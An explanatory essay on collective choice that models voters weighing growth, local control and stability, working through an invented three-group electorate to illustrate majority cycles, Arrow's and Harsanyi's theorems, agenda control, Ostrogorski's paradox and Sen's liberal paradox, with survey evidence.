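# How voters weigh economic growth, local control and stability, and what their differences mean for collective choice

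## Growth, local control and stability as things a voter can want

Collective choice is the process by which people who want different things arrive at one decision. Elections, referendums and committee votes are examples. Much of the argument over these decisions is about facts, such as whether a trade deal will raise wages or a new railway will lose money. But voters who agree on every fact can still want opposite things, because they care about different results of the same policy. A plan to build a large new town might make a region richer, take control over planning away from residents, and transform the place within ten years. One voter may care most about the income, another about who makes the decision, and a third about how fast the place changes.

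### The three objectives

*Growth* is a rise in average income or output. Governments usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP) per head, the value of what a country produces in a year divided by its population. Since this is an average, it can rise while many people's incomes stand still. The idea is also less familiar to voters than politicians tend to assume. Lesh and Turner asked 3,001 UK voters what it means if GDP grows, and about a third said they were uncertain or did not know (*A Growth Mindset?*, 2026).

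*Local control* means that the smaller community affected by a decision makes that decision. The states that signed the Council of Europe's *European Charter of Local Self-Government* (1985) agreed that public responsibilities should generally fall to "those authorities which are closest to the citizen", though the size of a task and the needs of efficiency could justify giving it to a more distant authority. The charter covers local authorities, but residents of a neighbourhood may also want control over building, those of a region over its buses, and those of a nation inside a larger union over its laws. What counts as local depends on where a person lives. More in Common's *What Britons want from Burnham* (2026) studied public hopes for Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, who was then bidding to become prime minister. In its focus groups, some voters from around Wigan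 feared that power leaving London would get no further than Manchester.

*Stability* means that work, population and surroundings change slowly enough for people to adapt. A voter can want this without objecting to where the change is heading. The economic historian Karl Polanyi separated the direction of change from its rate, a distinction central to CIPS's *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* (2025). His example was the enclosure of English farmland, when landowners fenced off fields and turned many of them over to sheep. The Tudor and early Stuart monarchs never stopped enclosure, but Polanyi thought they slowed it and so gave displaced people time to find other work. Other people want stability for its own sake. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott, whom Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher* quotes, described conservatism as a disposition to prefer the familiar to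 the unknown, which is a taste rather than a calculation about how hard it is to adjust.

Wanting stability in this sense is different from wanting cautious policy. More in Common found that 52% of Britons wanted smaller, gradual changes in July 2024 and 38% wanted more radical ones. By July 2026, the figures were 36% and 42%. This shift may not mean that far fewer people want stability, because a voter can want a radical policy, such as a drastic cut in immigration, so that their town changes more slowly.

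### Agreement on growth, disagreement on its priority

Political scientists of the 1950s often pictured voters as points on a line from left to right, each choosing the nearest party. Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, objected that on some issues all voters want the same thing. He called these valence issues, and those on which voters want different policies position issues. Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023), in *Party strategies*, give the economy as an example. All voters prefer a strong economy to a weak one, so the state of the economy is a valence issue, but whether to strengthen it by raising taxes and benefits or by cutting them is a position issue. *Economic voting theory, Testing new dimensions* observes that research on how the economy affects elections has mostly treated the economy as a valence issue, with voters backing the governing party only if they see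 prosperity.

Holland (2023), in *Making the Public Work*, a study of support for a subway in Bogotá, argues that on valence issues, where nearly everyone wants the same thing, people differ mainly in how far they will prioritise it, or pay for it, when it competes with other uses of the money. British polling on growth fits this. In Lesh and Turner's survey for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, 93% called economic growth important, but only 24% put it among their top three priorities for the government, behind the cost of living (58%), lower migration (49%) and health and social care (35%). The 93% figure means very little on its own, because respondents could call as many things important as they liked, and most goals on the list scored above 80%.

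Naming a trade-off has a similar effect. In the poll behind Ipsos' *Nearly half favour improving the economy nationally over regional development* (2026), 59% of British adults agreed that growth does more good than harm, and 13% thought the reverse. Yet 44% would put protecting the environment first even if that harmed growth, while 24% would put growth first even if that harmed the environment.

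Local control and stability are less clearly valence issues than growth is. Some people would rather have one set of rules for the whole country, and some find a slow-changing place stifling. They may see more local control or more stability as irrelevant to a policy's merit, or as a drawback.

### A voter's objective function

An objective function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. The simplest useful version is a weighted sum:

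score = (weight on growth × growth) + (weight on local control × local control) + (weight on stability × stability)

Each weight records how much one objective counts relative to the others. Only the ratios matter: doubling all three weights doubles every score and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so it is convenient to make the weights add up to 1. The ratio between two weights is also the rate at which the voter will trade one objective for the other. Someone with a weight of 0.8 on growth and 0.1 on local control will give up a point of growth only in return for at least eight points of local control. (The size of a "point" is a choice made by whoever draws up the scale, so a weight means nothing until the scale is fixed.)

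Nobody carries such a formula around in their head. The case for using it is that it approximates a much wider class of preferences, provided that the changes are small. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, write the change in a person's well-being as a sum over all the things the person cares about:

change in utility ≈ sum of (marginal utility of each thing × change in that thing)

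Marginal utility is how much better off a little more of something would make a person, given what the person already has. The weights in the simple formula are marginal utilities, so they can change as circumstances do. Benjamin and colleagues therefore propose that governments re-estimate the weights regularly, much as statisticians re-measure prices.

### A three-group example

In an invented electorate, voters face three policies and all agree on what each would do. On a scale from 0 to 10 for growth, local control and stability, in that order, X scores (9, 1, 5), Y scores (5, 9, 1) and Z scores (1, 5, 9). X might be a national building programme run from the capital, Y a rapid transfer of powers to the regions, and Z a policy of leaving most things as they are.

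Growth-first voters make up 40% of the electorate, local-first voters 35% and stability-first voters 25%. Each voter puts a weight of 0.8 on the main objective and 0.1 on each of the others. A growth-first voter therefore gives X a score of 0.8 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.8. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Group | Share of voters | X | Y | Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-first | 40% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 | X, Y, Z |
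| Local-first | 35% | 2.2 | 7.8 | 5.0 | Y, Z, X |
| Stability-first | 25% | 5.0 | 2.2 | 7.8 | Z, X, Y |

Each group has a favourite, an acceptable second choice and an option it dislikes, and no group has a majority. The example is deliberately simplified. Real voters don't fall into three blocs, and they rarely agree on what a policy would do.

### Four reasons for ranking policies differently

In the example, voters differ only in their weights. Different values are only one possible reason for this, since two people in the same position who expect the same results may care about different things.

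Voters may also differ in how much they already have. If two people have the same tastes, and the benefit each gets from an extra pound is inversely proportional to their income, then an extra £1,000 a year benefits someone on £20,000 about four times as much as someone on £80,000. The poorer person will put more weight on income relative to other things, but their priorities would switch if their incomes did. Holland mentions this as one reason why public goods may appeal more to the well-off.

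Personal stakes are a separate matter, because a policy that raises average income doesn't raise everyone's. In Lesh and Turner's survey, 81% thought that large corporations benefit from growth and 81% thought that the government does, but only 52% thought that they themselves do. A voter can value income highly, be short of it, and still expect little benefit from a growth policy. Stakes can also be hard for outsiders to guess. Holland expected that people living near the planned Bogotá subway might support it more than those further away, but found little sign of this. The strongest supporters were upper-class residents, who use public transport least. Focus groups revealed that they wanted *other* people to take the train and leave the roads clear.

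Finally, voters hold different beliefs about what policies do. IPPR's *On home ground* presents the transfer of power to English regions as a way to get growth. If it is one, the two goals hardly conflict. But in July 2026 polling by Opinium, 32% thought local mayors and councils were better placed than central government to improve economic opportunities in their communities, and many were undecided. Beliefs about what causes growth are no more settled. Lesh and Turner found that 75% blamed high taxes for Britain's weak growth and 77% blamed a lack of investment in public services, so many must have blamed both.

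A vote alone does not tell these four apart. Take a contest between X and Y, and consider four people who all vote for Y:

- A local-first voter, who scores Y at 7.8 and X at 2.2.
- A voter with growth-first weights who doubts the forecasts and thinks that X would deliver 4 points of growth instead of 9. X's score drops to 3.8, below Y's 5.0.
- A voter with growth-first weights who believes the forecasts, but whose own town would see only 4 of the 9 points. If she scores policies by what reaches her town, the arithmetic is identical.
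- A voter who was growth-first when he was poor. He is now comfortable but has almost no say over his surroundings, and his weights have moved to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. He scores Y at 6.6 and X at 4.6.

These voters cast the same ballot, but different things would change their votes. Good evidence that X works might persuade the doubter, and money spent in the neglected town might persuade its resident. The comfortable voter might accept X once he had more say at home. None of this would do much to persuade the local-first voter, who objects to X itself.

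The same difficulty arises in polling. More in Common found 65% support for devolution, the transfer of powers from central government to regions and localities, among people who think that Burnham cares about their area, and 32% among those who don't. The pollsters suggest that people may oppose devolution less out of ideology than because they doubt it would benefit them. That seems plausible, but supporting devolution could also make people more likely to think that a politician who promises it cares about their area.

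### Rules for combining voters, and the evidence about them

Majority rule picks whichever of two options more people prefer, regardless of how strongly they prefer it. With three options and rankings like those in the example, it can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. A social welfare function is a rule that combines all individuals' preferences or utilities into one ranking for society. GDP is the total market value of what a country produces. Governments often use it as a proxy for how well off people are, although it leaves out much that people care about.

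A theorem can establish what must happen if voters have certain preferences and a voting rule has certain properties. Finding out whether actual voters have those preferences requires asking or watching them.

Opinion surveys show how many people hold a view and how that number changes over time, but respondents give up nothing by answering, and the wording affects what they say. Choice experiments better measure how much weight people give each aim. The researcher offers people pairs of options with randomly varied features and infers how much a feature matters from how often it changes their choice. The two methods can disagree even within one study. When More in Common asked Britons directly, 44% preferred targeted help with the cost of living even if it did nothing for growth, and 42% preferred broader growth. When respondents chose between whole policy packages, without being told they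 were trading one aim against the other, they tended to favour help with the cost of living. The second result is probably the better guide to how people weigh concrete offers, though the choices were still hypothetical.

Referendums are the best evidence of what people will vote for, because the results have real consequences. They are weaker evidence of why people vote as they do, since one yes or no has to cover everything in the proposal. Benjamin and colleagues add that voters often know too little about a policy's effects and may predict them wrongly, so even a referendum on that one policy can fail to show what they want. An ordinary ballot also doesn't record how much a voter cares, a problem that tests of voting methods address. Holland, for instance, gave the Bogotá respondents a fixed budget to spread across several issues, so that putting more into one left less for the others.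 Such tests can show whether a method separates strong supporters from lukewarm ones, but a high bid for the subway could still come from any of the four sources.

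## Theory: majority votes among people with different priorities

### A majority cycle

Suppose the three groups in the invented electorate vote on the policies two at a time. Growth-first and stability-first voters both prefer X, the building programme, to Y, the transfer of powers, so X beats Y with 65% of the vote. Growth-first and local-first voters both prefer Y to Z, the policy of leaving most things alone, so Y beats Z with 75%. Local-first and stability-first voters both prefer Z to X, so Z beats X with 60%, although one would expect X to win comfortably given the first two results.

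This is a majority cycle, in which each voter ranks the policies consistently but majority votes do not produce a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785. Economists call an option that beats every other in two-way votes a Condorcet winner. The example has no Condorcet winner, so whichever policy the country adopts, a majority would prefer another.

A committee that has to decide anyway will often put two options to a vote and then set the winner against the third. In a cycle, the order settles the result:

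| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X beats Y, 65–35 | Z beats X, 60–40 | Z |
| Y beats Z, 75–25 | X beats Y, 65–35 | X |
| Z beats X, 60–40 | Y beats Z, 75–25 | Y |

In this cycle, the option that enters last wins. Bochsler (2009) points out in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern* that parliaments using this procedure normally bring in the status quo last, so a cycle ends in no change. If Z is the status quo, it survives even though only a quarter of voters rank it first and three quarters prefer Y.

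Voters who anticipate this may vote differently. In the top row's order, for example, growth-first voters can work out that if X wins the first vote, it will lose the second to Z, which they like least. They do better to vote for Y in the first vote. Y then wins that vote with 75% and beats Z in the second. When everyone reasons like this, the order still decides the result (the three orders now produce Y, Z and X), but the option that enters last no longer has an advantage.

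### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a better rule than pairwise majority would avoid the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked what any such rule could achieve. He considered social welfare functions that use nothing but people's rankings of the options, and he listed conditions that a reasonable one should meet. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), there are five:

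- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences society follows every time, whatever everyone else wants.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

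Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting fails the social ordering condition, as the example shows, but meets the others. The Borda count instead fails the independence condition. It has voters give two points to their favourite of three options, one to their second choice and none to the last. For every 100 voters in the example, Y gets 110 points, X gets 105 and Z gets 85. Suppose that growth-first voters move Z up to second place. Y then falls to 70 points and drops behind X, although nobody has changed how they rank X against Y.

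A standard proof of the theorem relies on the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do, no matter what anyone else thinks. The whole electorate is decisive by weak Pareto. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

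The three-group example shows how the shrinking works. Suppose that growth-first and local-first voters are decisive together. They all prefer Y to Z, so society must rank Y above Z. If society also ranks X above Z, growth-first voters have prevailed against everyone else, because only they prefer X to Z. If society does not rank X above Z, it must rank Y above X, and local-first voters have prevailed against everyone else, because only they prefer Y to X. By independence, the group that prevailed alone will do so whenever people divide in the same way over that pair of options.

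The last step is to show that a group that can decide one pair can decide every pair. Suppose growth-first voters can prevail alone on X over Z. Suppose also that they rank X first, Z second and Y third, while everyone else puts Z above both X and Y. Society must rank X above Z because growth-first voters prevail there, and Z above Y because everyone agrees, so it must rank X above Y. The other voters could rank X and Y either way, so growth-first voters must also be decisive for X over Y. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

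Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that most elections produce cycles. A rule can fail the unrestricted domain condition because of rankings that nobody holds. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Arrow left out how strongly people feel because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. Anyone who thinks such comparisons make sense can avoid the theorem's conclusion by using them, and some of the ballots discussed later try to record strength of feeling.

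Independence is also open to doubt. The political scientist Gerry Mackie (2003, as recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) objected that the condition excludes information most people would call relevant. When we compare Al Gore with George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election, it seems right to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but independence also requires us to ignore what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

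Another way to resolve a cycle is to add compromises to the list of options. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give the example of 100 delegates choosing between four budgets, where majorities of 70, 55 and 55 form a cycle among three of them. Now the delegates can also adopt mixtures of the budgets. If each delegate compares two mixtures by drawing one budget at random from each, and prefers the mixture more likely to yield the better budget, there is always a mixture that no other option beats. In the three-group example, the same method gives 50% X, 20% Y and 30% Z. These assumptions leave no room for diminishing returns, as Brandl and Brandt acknowledge, and some projects, such as a railway, may be useless if only half built.

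### One issue: the median voter

Majority voting works well when people disagree about only one thing. Suppose five voters are deciding only how many homes to build, and their ideal numbers are 1,000, 3,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 9,000. Each voter likes a proposal less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. The economist Duncan Black called such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of them rises to one peak and then falls.

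In 1948 Black showed that, when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's ideal is a Condorcet winner. Here the five ideals are 1,000, 3,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 9,000, so the median is 4,000. The voters at 1,000, 3,000 and 4,000 prefer it to any higher number, and those at 4,000, 8,000 and 9,000 prefer it to any lower one. It makes no difference how extreme the other voters are. If the voter at 9,000 wanted 90,000 instead, 4,000 would still win.

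With three options on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. In the three-group example, local-first voters rank X last, stability-first voters rank Y last and growth-first voters rank Z last. So no arrangement of the policies on a line makes every group's preferences single-peaked. This happens because the policies differ in three respects and the groups care about different ones, not because the voters are confused.

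### Several issues: Plott and McKelvey

Models of voting on several issues often use a distance formula. With individual weights, it is:

u_i(x) = −Σ_k w_ik (x_k − x*_ik)²

Here x_k is policy x's position on issue k, x*_ik is voter i's preferred position, and w_ik is how much voter i cares about that issue. The score is zero at the voter's ideal policy and falls as the policy moves away, fastest on the issues with the most weight. In the weighted sum used earlier, more growth or more local control always raises the score, but in this formula it lowers the score once it goes past the voter's ideal.

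Two voters with the same ideal can still vote on opposite sides if they weigh the issues differently. Suppose both would like house building and local powers each to stand at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Policy P offers 6 on building and 3 on local powers, while policy Q offers 3 on building and 6 on local powers. On each issue, a policy loses points equal to its squared distance from the ideal multiplied by the voter's weight on that issue. A voter with a weight of 0.8 on building and 0.2 on local powers scores P at −1.8 and Q at −7.2, and so prefers P. A voter with the opposite weights gives the opposite scores and prefers Q.

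Each voter's preferences are still single-peaked along any straight line through the space of policies, so every line has its own median. But there may be no policy that is the median on every line through it. A policy can be the median on both building and local powers and still lose to a proposal that changes both.

The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 when a policy can survive every challenge by majority vote. Apart from a voter whose ideal is the policy itself, the voters must divide into pairs whose members want to move the policy in exactly opposite directions. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) states the condition for general utility functions, so we can see how the weights voters give to different goals affect it.

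Three voters face the same two issues, building and local powers. Anna's ideal is (7, 7), Ben's is (3, 3) and Carol's is (5, 5), and each puts half their weight on each issue. No proposal can beat (5, 5), because Carol opposes any change and Anna and Ben want to move in exactly opposite directions. Suppose Anna's weights then change to 0.8 on building and 0.2 on local powers, with all ideals unchanged, and someone proposes (5.5, 4), a little more building and less local power. Anna's score rises from −4 to −3.6 and Ben's from −4 to about −3.6, so they outvote Carol. Anna gets more building, which she now cares about most, and Ben gets the cut in local powers that he always wanted.

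McKelvey and colleagues conclude that stable policies would also be rare in large electorates. They show that, for a policy to be stable, the share of voters who want to move it in any range of directions must equal the share who want to move it in the opposite range, unless a block of voters has its ideal exactly at that policy.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, shows that if every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. Someone who controls the agenda, knows how everyone will vote and can call as many votes as necessary can therefore get whatever policy they want. The 1976 proof covers voters who weigh all issues equally. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extends the result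 to a much wider class of preferences, including those of voters who each weigh the issues differently, and finds that the chain can end at a policy that every voter likes less than some alternative.

*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) uses geometry to explain why, for two equally weighted issues. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal policies on either side of it. An unbeaten policy exists only if all the median lines cross at one point. Usually they only pass near each other, and the smallest circle that touches them all is called the yolk. Any starting policy is on the same side of some median line as the centre of the yolk. A majority prefers points across that line, almost as far as the policy's mirror image, and some of these are further from the centre than the policy was. Repeating this step moves the policy further out. Once it is far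 enough away, a majority will prefer any target much closer to the centre, so the agenda setter can use one last vote to move the policy wherever they want.

### Limits on agenda control

In 1980, Fiorina and Shepsle reported in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* that some scholars thought these results ruled out a science of politics, while others were less worried. Much of the later work supports the second group, at least on how much an agenda setter can control the outcome.

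One limit on agenda control is that moving policy far from the centre may take too many votes to be practical. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, show that agenda control gets harder as the yolk gets smaller, because no single vote can move policy further from the centre by more than twice the yolk's radius. If the radius were 0.2 on a ten-point scale, moving policy four points outward would take at least ten votes, and the proposals would have to jump back and forth across the space. Voters would also have to support each new proposal even when they barely preferred it to the last one.

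The agenda setter's power also depends on procedure. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast (1984), whose result Feld and colleagues discuss, studied votes in which the agenda is public in advance and voters think ahead, as the growth-first voters did above. The setter then can't reach any policy that the status quo covers, meaning one that loses both to the status quo and to every policy that beats the status quo. If the status quo must enter the last vote, the setter has even less power, because the final choice has to beat it directly, so the setter can at best pick a favourite from the policies that do.

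Legislatures can also make it hard to change policy on several issues at once. If members may only amend one issue at a time, the policy at the members' median position on every issue is stable, even though a proposal that changed two issues together could beat it. Shepsle called this a structure-induced equilibrium. The result is predictable, but whoever divides up the issues partly determines it.

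Another option, reviewed in Crès and Tvede's *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (2025), is to require more than a simple majority for change. For general preferences over three issues, a stable policy is guaranteed only if overturning the status quo takes more than 75% of the vote, and this threshold rises with the number of issues. Under some restrictions on how preferences are spread, 64% is enough. A 64% rule would break the cycle in the three-group example, because Z's 60% could no longer overturn X. But such a rule favours people who want stability over people who want change of any kind.

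Crès and Tvede suggest that voters' own caution may make policy stable. In their model, an ordinary voter accepts small changes in any direction within 90 degrees of the one they like best. Voters who are attached to the status quo, or unsure what the alternatives involve, accept a narrower range of directions. If every voter's limit is below 45 degrees, a stable policy exists however many issues there are. This is a demanding condition, but a much weaker one is enough when voters' ideal policies are scattered at random over very many issues.

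### How often majorities cycle

The political scientist William Riker (1982) took Arrow's theorem to show that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Mackie replied that the evidence for actual cycles was weak. Many reported cases relied on voter rankings that researchers had assumed, since ordinary ballots don't record rankings.

Better data have mostly supported Mackie. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates. They converted the ratings into rankings and ran every pairwise contest. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did, and that cycle vanished once they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.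 Even among parties not in contention, cycles appeared in only five of 8,099 sets of three.

Voters in these elections did not all have single-peaked preferences, and in most countries their ratings reflected two or three underlying dimensions. But their preferences were far enough from random to avoid cycles. In the Dutch election of 2017, three parties were nearly level in their pairwise contests, but fewer than 20% of respondents ranked D66, the one in the middle, last of the three. A cycle would have required one particular ranking to be more common, and only about 5% of respondents held it.

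Cycles may be more common outside politics. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examines a wide range of data, including sports results, and finds a Condorcet winner in 86% of cases. The figure is only 37% for rankings of cities, although in a further 28% of these, at least one city beat or tied every rival.

The surveys are strong evidence about parties and candidates but much weaker evidence about policy, because McKelvey's theorem concerns every policy anyone could propose, and nobody asked the respondents about those. Even when one of nine parties is the clear winner, a majority could still prefer a cleverly designed alternative to its programme. Voters' rankings of Brexit options, covered with the choice experiments below, are a closer test.

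A 2004 referendum in the Swiss canton of Bern produced a cycle. Voters compared the existing pay system for state employees and two reforms. Parliament wanted to replace automatic pay rises with rises based on performance, and a "people's amendment" would have gone half as far. Bochsler reports that 51.6% preferred parliament's plan to the status quo, 50.6% preferred the status quo to the people's amendment, and 51.1% preferred the people's amendment to parliament's plan. Parliament's plan became law because it was the only reform to beat the status quo. Under the usual parliamentary procedure, the status quo would have survived.

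Bochsler argues that this cycle probably came from tactical voting. The options lay on a single line, where single-peaked preferences would have ruled out a cycle, but right-wing parties had told their supporters to rank the halfway option last, below the status quo that they wanted to replace. If so, the cycle supports Riker less than it first seems to, and we can learn little from it about what happens when people have different priorities.

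### Packages and Ostrogorski's paradox

Voters seldom get to decide each issue separately. A party manifesto or a trade deal is a package, and a majority can reject a package while agreeing with every part of it. The paradox takes its name from Moisey Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties. Suppose that sides A and B disagree about a building programme, about local powers and about the pace of change:

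| Share of voters | Building | Local powers | Pace of change | Preferred package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | B | B | B |
| 20% | B | A | B | B |
| 20% | B | B | A | B |
| 40% | A | A | A | A |
| **Total for A** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** | **40%** |

Side A wins each of three issues with 60% of the vote. But 60% of voters agree with side B on two of the three issues, so if everyone votes for the package they agree with on more issues, B's package wins.

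The outcome here also depends on how voters weight the issues. A voter in the top row who puts more than half her weight on building will choose package A, because it matches her view on that issue. If voters in the other two small groups also put more than half their weight on their own issues, A would win unanimously, even though no one had changed their mind about any issue. We therefore can't tell from a vote on a package which policies a majority supports unless we also know the voters' weights.

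The paradox also contains a majority cycle. Package B beats package A, but 60% would then vote to replace B's policy on building with A's, 60% would do the same for local powers, and 60% for the pace of change, which brings the country back to package A. This assumes that people's views on one issue don't depend on the outcome of the others. Package A has the same weakness as Shepsle's equilibrium, because a policy that is safe against every change to a single issue can still lose to a change in all of them.

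To prevent such packages, Swiss law requires each referendum question to stick to one subject. But people may want one measure only if another passes, and they can't express that in separate yes-or-no votes. For example, a voter might accept the building programme only if residents get a say over it.

### Protected local decisions

People who want local control may think that some questions should never go to a national vote, however large the majority. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that a similar claim about individuals can conflict even with unanimity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if at least two people each have the final say over some matter of their own, and people may have any preferences, no rule for collective choice can always both protect those decisions and follow unanimous preferences.

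The same logic applies to towns. Suppose a company wants to build a power plant in either Easton or Weston, and the wind blows from the west. Residents of Easton would most like no plant, then a plant on the eastern edge of their own town, where the smoke would blow away from them, and would least like a plant upwind in Weston. Residents of Weston want the jobs but not the lorries, so they would most like the plant in Easton, then in Weston, and would least like no plant.

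If each town has the final say over its own land, Easton refuses the plant because it would rather have no plant than host one. Weston accepts because it would rather host the plant than have none. The plant goes to Weston, but residents of both towns would have preferred it in Easton. Local control ranks Weston above no plant and no plant above Easton, while unanimity ranks Easton above Weston. Together these rankings form another cycle, this time without a majority vote.

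One reply, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard developed in 1974, is that people can waive their rights. Easton could agree to host the plant if Weston promises not to, and both would be better off. Sen doubted that such bargains would hold, and Easton would be tempted to cheat, since it would rather build nothing once Weston has given up its site. Still, two councils can sign a contract with penalties, which is easier to enforce than most private promises.

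Sen preferred to weaken the unanimity condition, on the grounds that some preferences shouldn't count. In his original example, a prude would rather read a book himself, though he disapproves of it, than let someone else enjoy it. It is easy to dismiss his preference because what the other person reads is none of his business, but much harder to dismiss the preferences of people in Easton, who would be breathing the smoke. Sen's argument is therefore less useful for towns, whose decisions usually affect the neighbours.

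Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that rights should restrict the options society chooses from rather than enter into its ranking of them. On this view, Easton and Weston simply use their rights, and there is no contradiction to resolve. But the plant still goes to Weston, even though the residents of both towns prefer the site in Easton.

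## Theory: what a single measure of welfare can and cannot represent

A single measure of welfare can take account of how strongly people feel, which a majority vote ignores, by adding up how much each policy is worth to everyone. For the invented electorate, we multiply each group's score for a policy by the group's share of voters and add the results:

| Measure | X (building programme) | Y (transfer of powers) | Z (little change) | Best |
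|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth alone | 9 | 5 | 1 | X |
| Summed scores | 5.14 | 5.28 | 4.58 | Y |
| Summed scores, with growth-first scores multiplied by 1.2 | 5.76 | 5.68 | 4.76 | X |

Y has the highest total score, although 65% of voters prefer X to Y. In a move from X to Y, growth-first and stability-first voters each lose 2.8 points, while local-first voters each gain 5.6. Local-first voters make up 35% of the electorate, so their total gain is slightly larger than the total loss of the other 65%. If growth is the only measure, X ranks highest, although 60% of voters prefer Z to X.

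Ranking policies by their summed scores can't produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order, and Arrow's theorem doesn't cover this method. But it needs information that rankings don't contain. If we multiply all the growth-first voters' scores by 1.2, those voters still rank the policies X, Y, Z, vote the same way in every contest and trade growth for local control at the same rate, but X now has the highest sum. Any multiplier above 1.125 has the same effect, and we couldn't tell from any record of how people vote whether to use one.

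Choosing the multiplier requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. Most people would agree that losing a home is worse than losing a view, but this comparison would have to be accurate to within about 12%, which is hard to achieve. One way to avoid the judgement is to give everyone's best option a score of 1 and everyone's worst a score of 0. Y stays ahead under this method, because each of the three groups' scores run from 2.2 to 7.8. But the method gives someone who is mildly interested in the question as much influence as someone whose livelihood depends on it.

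### Harsanyi's theorem

A society can combine utilities by adding them or by other methods, such as giving extra weight to whoever is worst off. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to show that adding is the right method.

The theorem uses a kind of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had defined through choices between gambles. A local-first voter scores Y at 7.8, Z at 5.0 and X at 2.2. If these are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the voter is indifferent between getting Z for certain and tossing a coin to decide between Y and X, because Z's score is exactly half-way between the other two. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three assumptions:

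- Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory, so a gamble is worth the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- Society's ranking of gambles follows the same theory.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, society ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is also better for someone.

It follows that society must rank policies by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The third assumption means that society's score for a gamble can depend only on how much utility each person expects from it. A coin toss between two policies gives each person the average of their utilities from the two, and society's score for the toss must also be the average of its scores for the two policies. Only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, always meets this requirement. If society added up squared utilities instead,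 its score for the coin toss could differ from that average.

Critics have questioned the assumptions. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society's ranking need not follow expected utility theory. Suppose a power plant has to go to either Easton or Weston, and the two sites are equally good for society. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than choosing Easton, but many people would think the coin toss fairer. Egalitarians can object to the third assumption. Suppose two people can either have 5 units of well-being each or toss a coin for 10.2, with nothing for the loser. Each expects 5.1 from the toss, so both prefer it, although it is certain to leave one of them with nothing.

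Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. They accepted the theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Suppose a voter would give up a middling policy for a gamble between her best and worst policies only if the best had at least a 70% chance. If her worst policy has a utility of 0 and her best has a utility of 100, the middling one has a utility of 70. Her well-being under the middling policy might be 70% of the way from worst to best, or it might be only half-way and she dislikes taking risks with her town. Harsanyi's sum uses 70 in both cases, but someone trying to add up well-being would need to know which is true. If everyone is cautious in the second way, his sum gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, which utilitarianism does not do.

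Greaves replies that words such as "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so there may be no fact about whether the policy is "really" half-way. On this view, it is legitimate to use gambles to give the word a scale, and the dispute is mostly about language. This reply is good if gambles are the only way to measure the size of a change in well-being, but weaker if people can judge directly that one change improved their life twice as much as another, as many of us think we can.

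Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but doubts that this feature supplies the moral argument Harsanyi needed. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) try to answer Sen formally by adding assumptions that give the theorem's conclusion a utilitarian meaning.

Greaves does accept the further criticism that Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights between people open. Each person's choices between gambles determine that person's scale, but not how it compares with anyone else's. Multiplying the growth-first voters' scores by 1.2 changes none of their choices between gambles, so the theorem does not determine whether X or Y is better for the electorate.

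### Differences in belief

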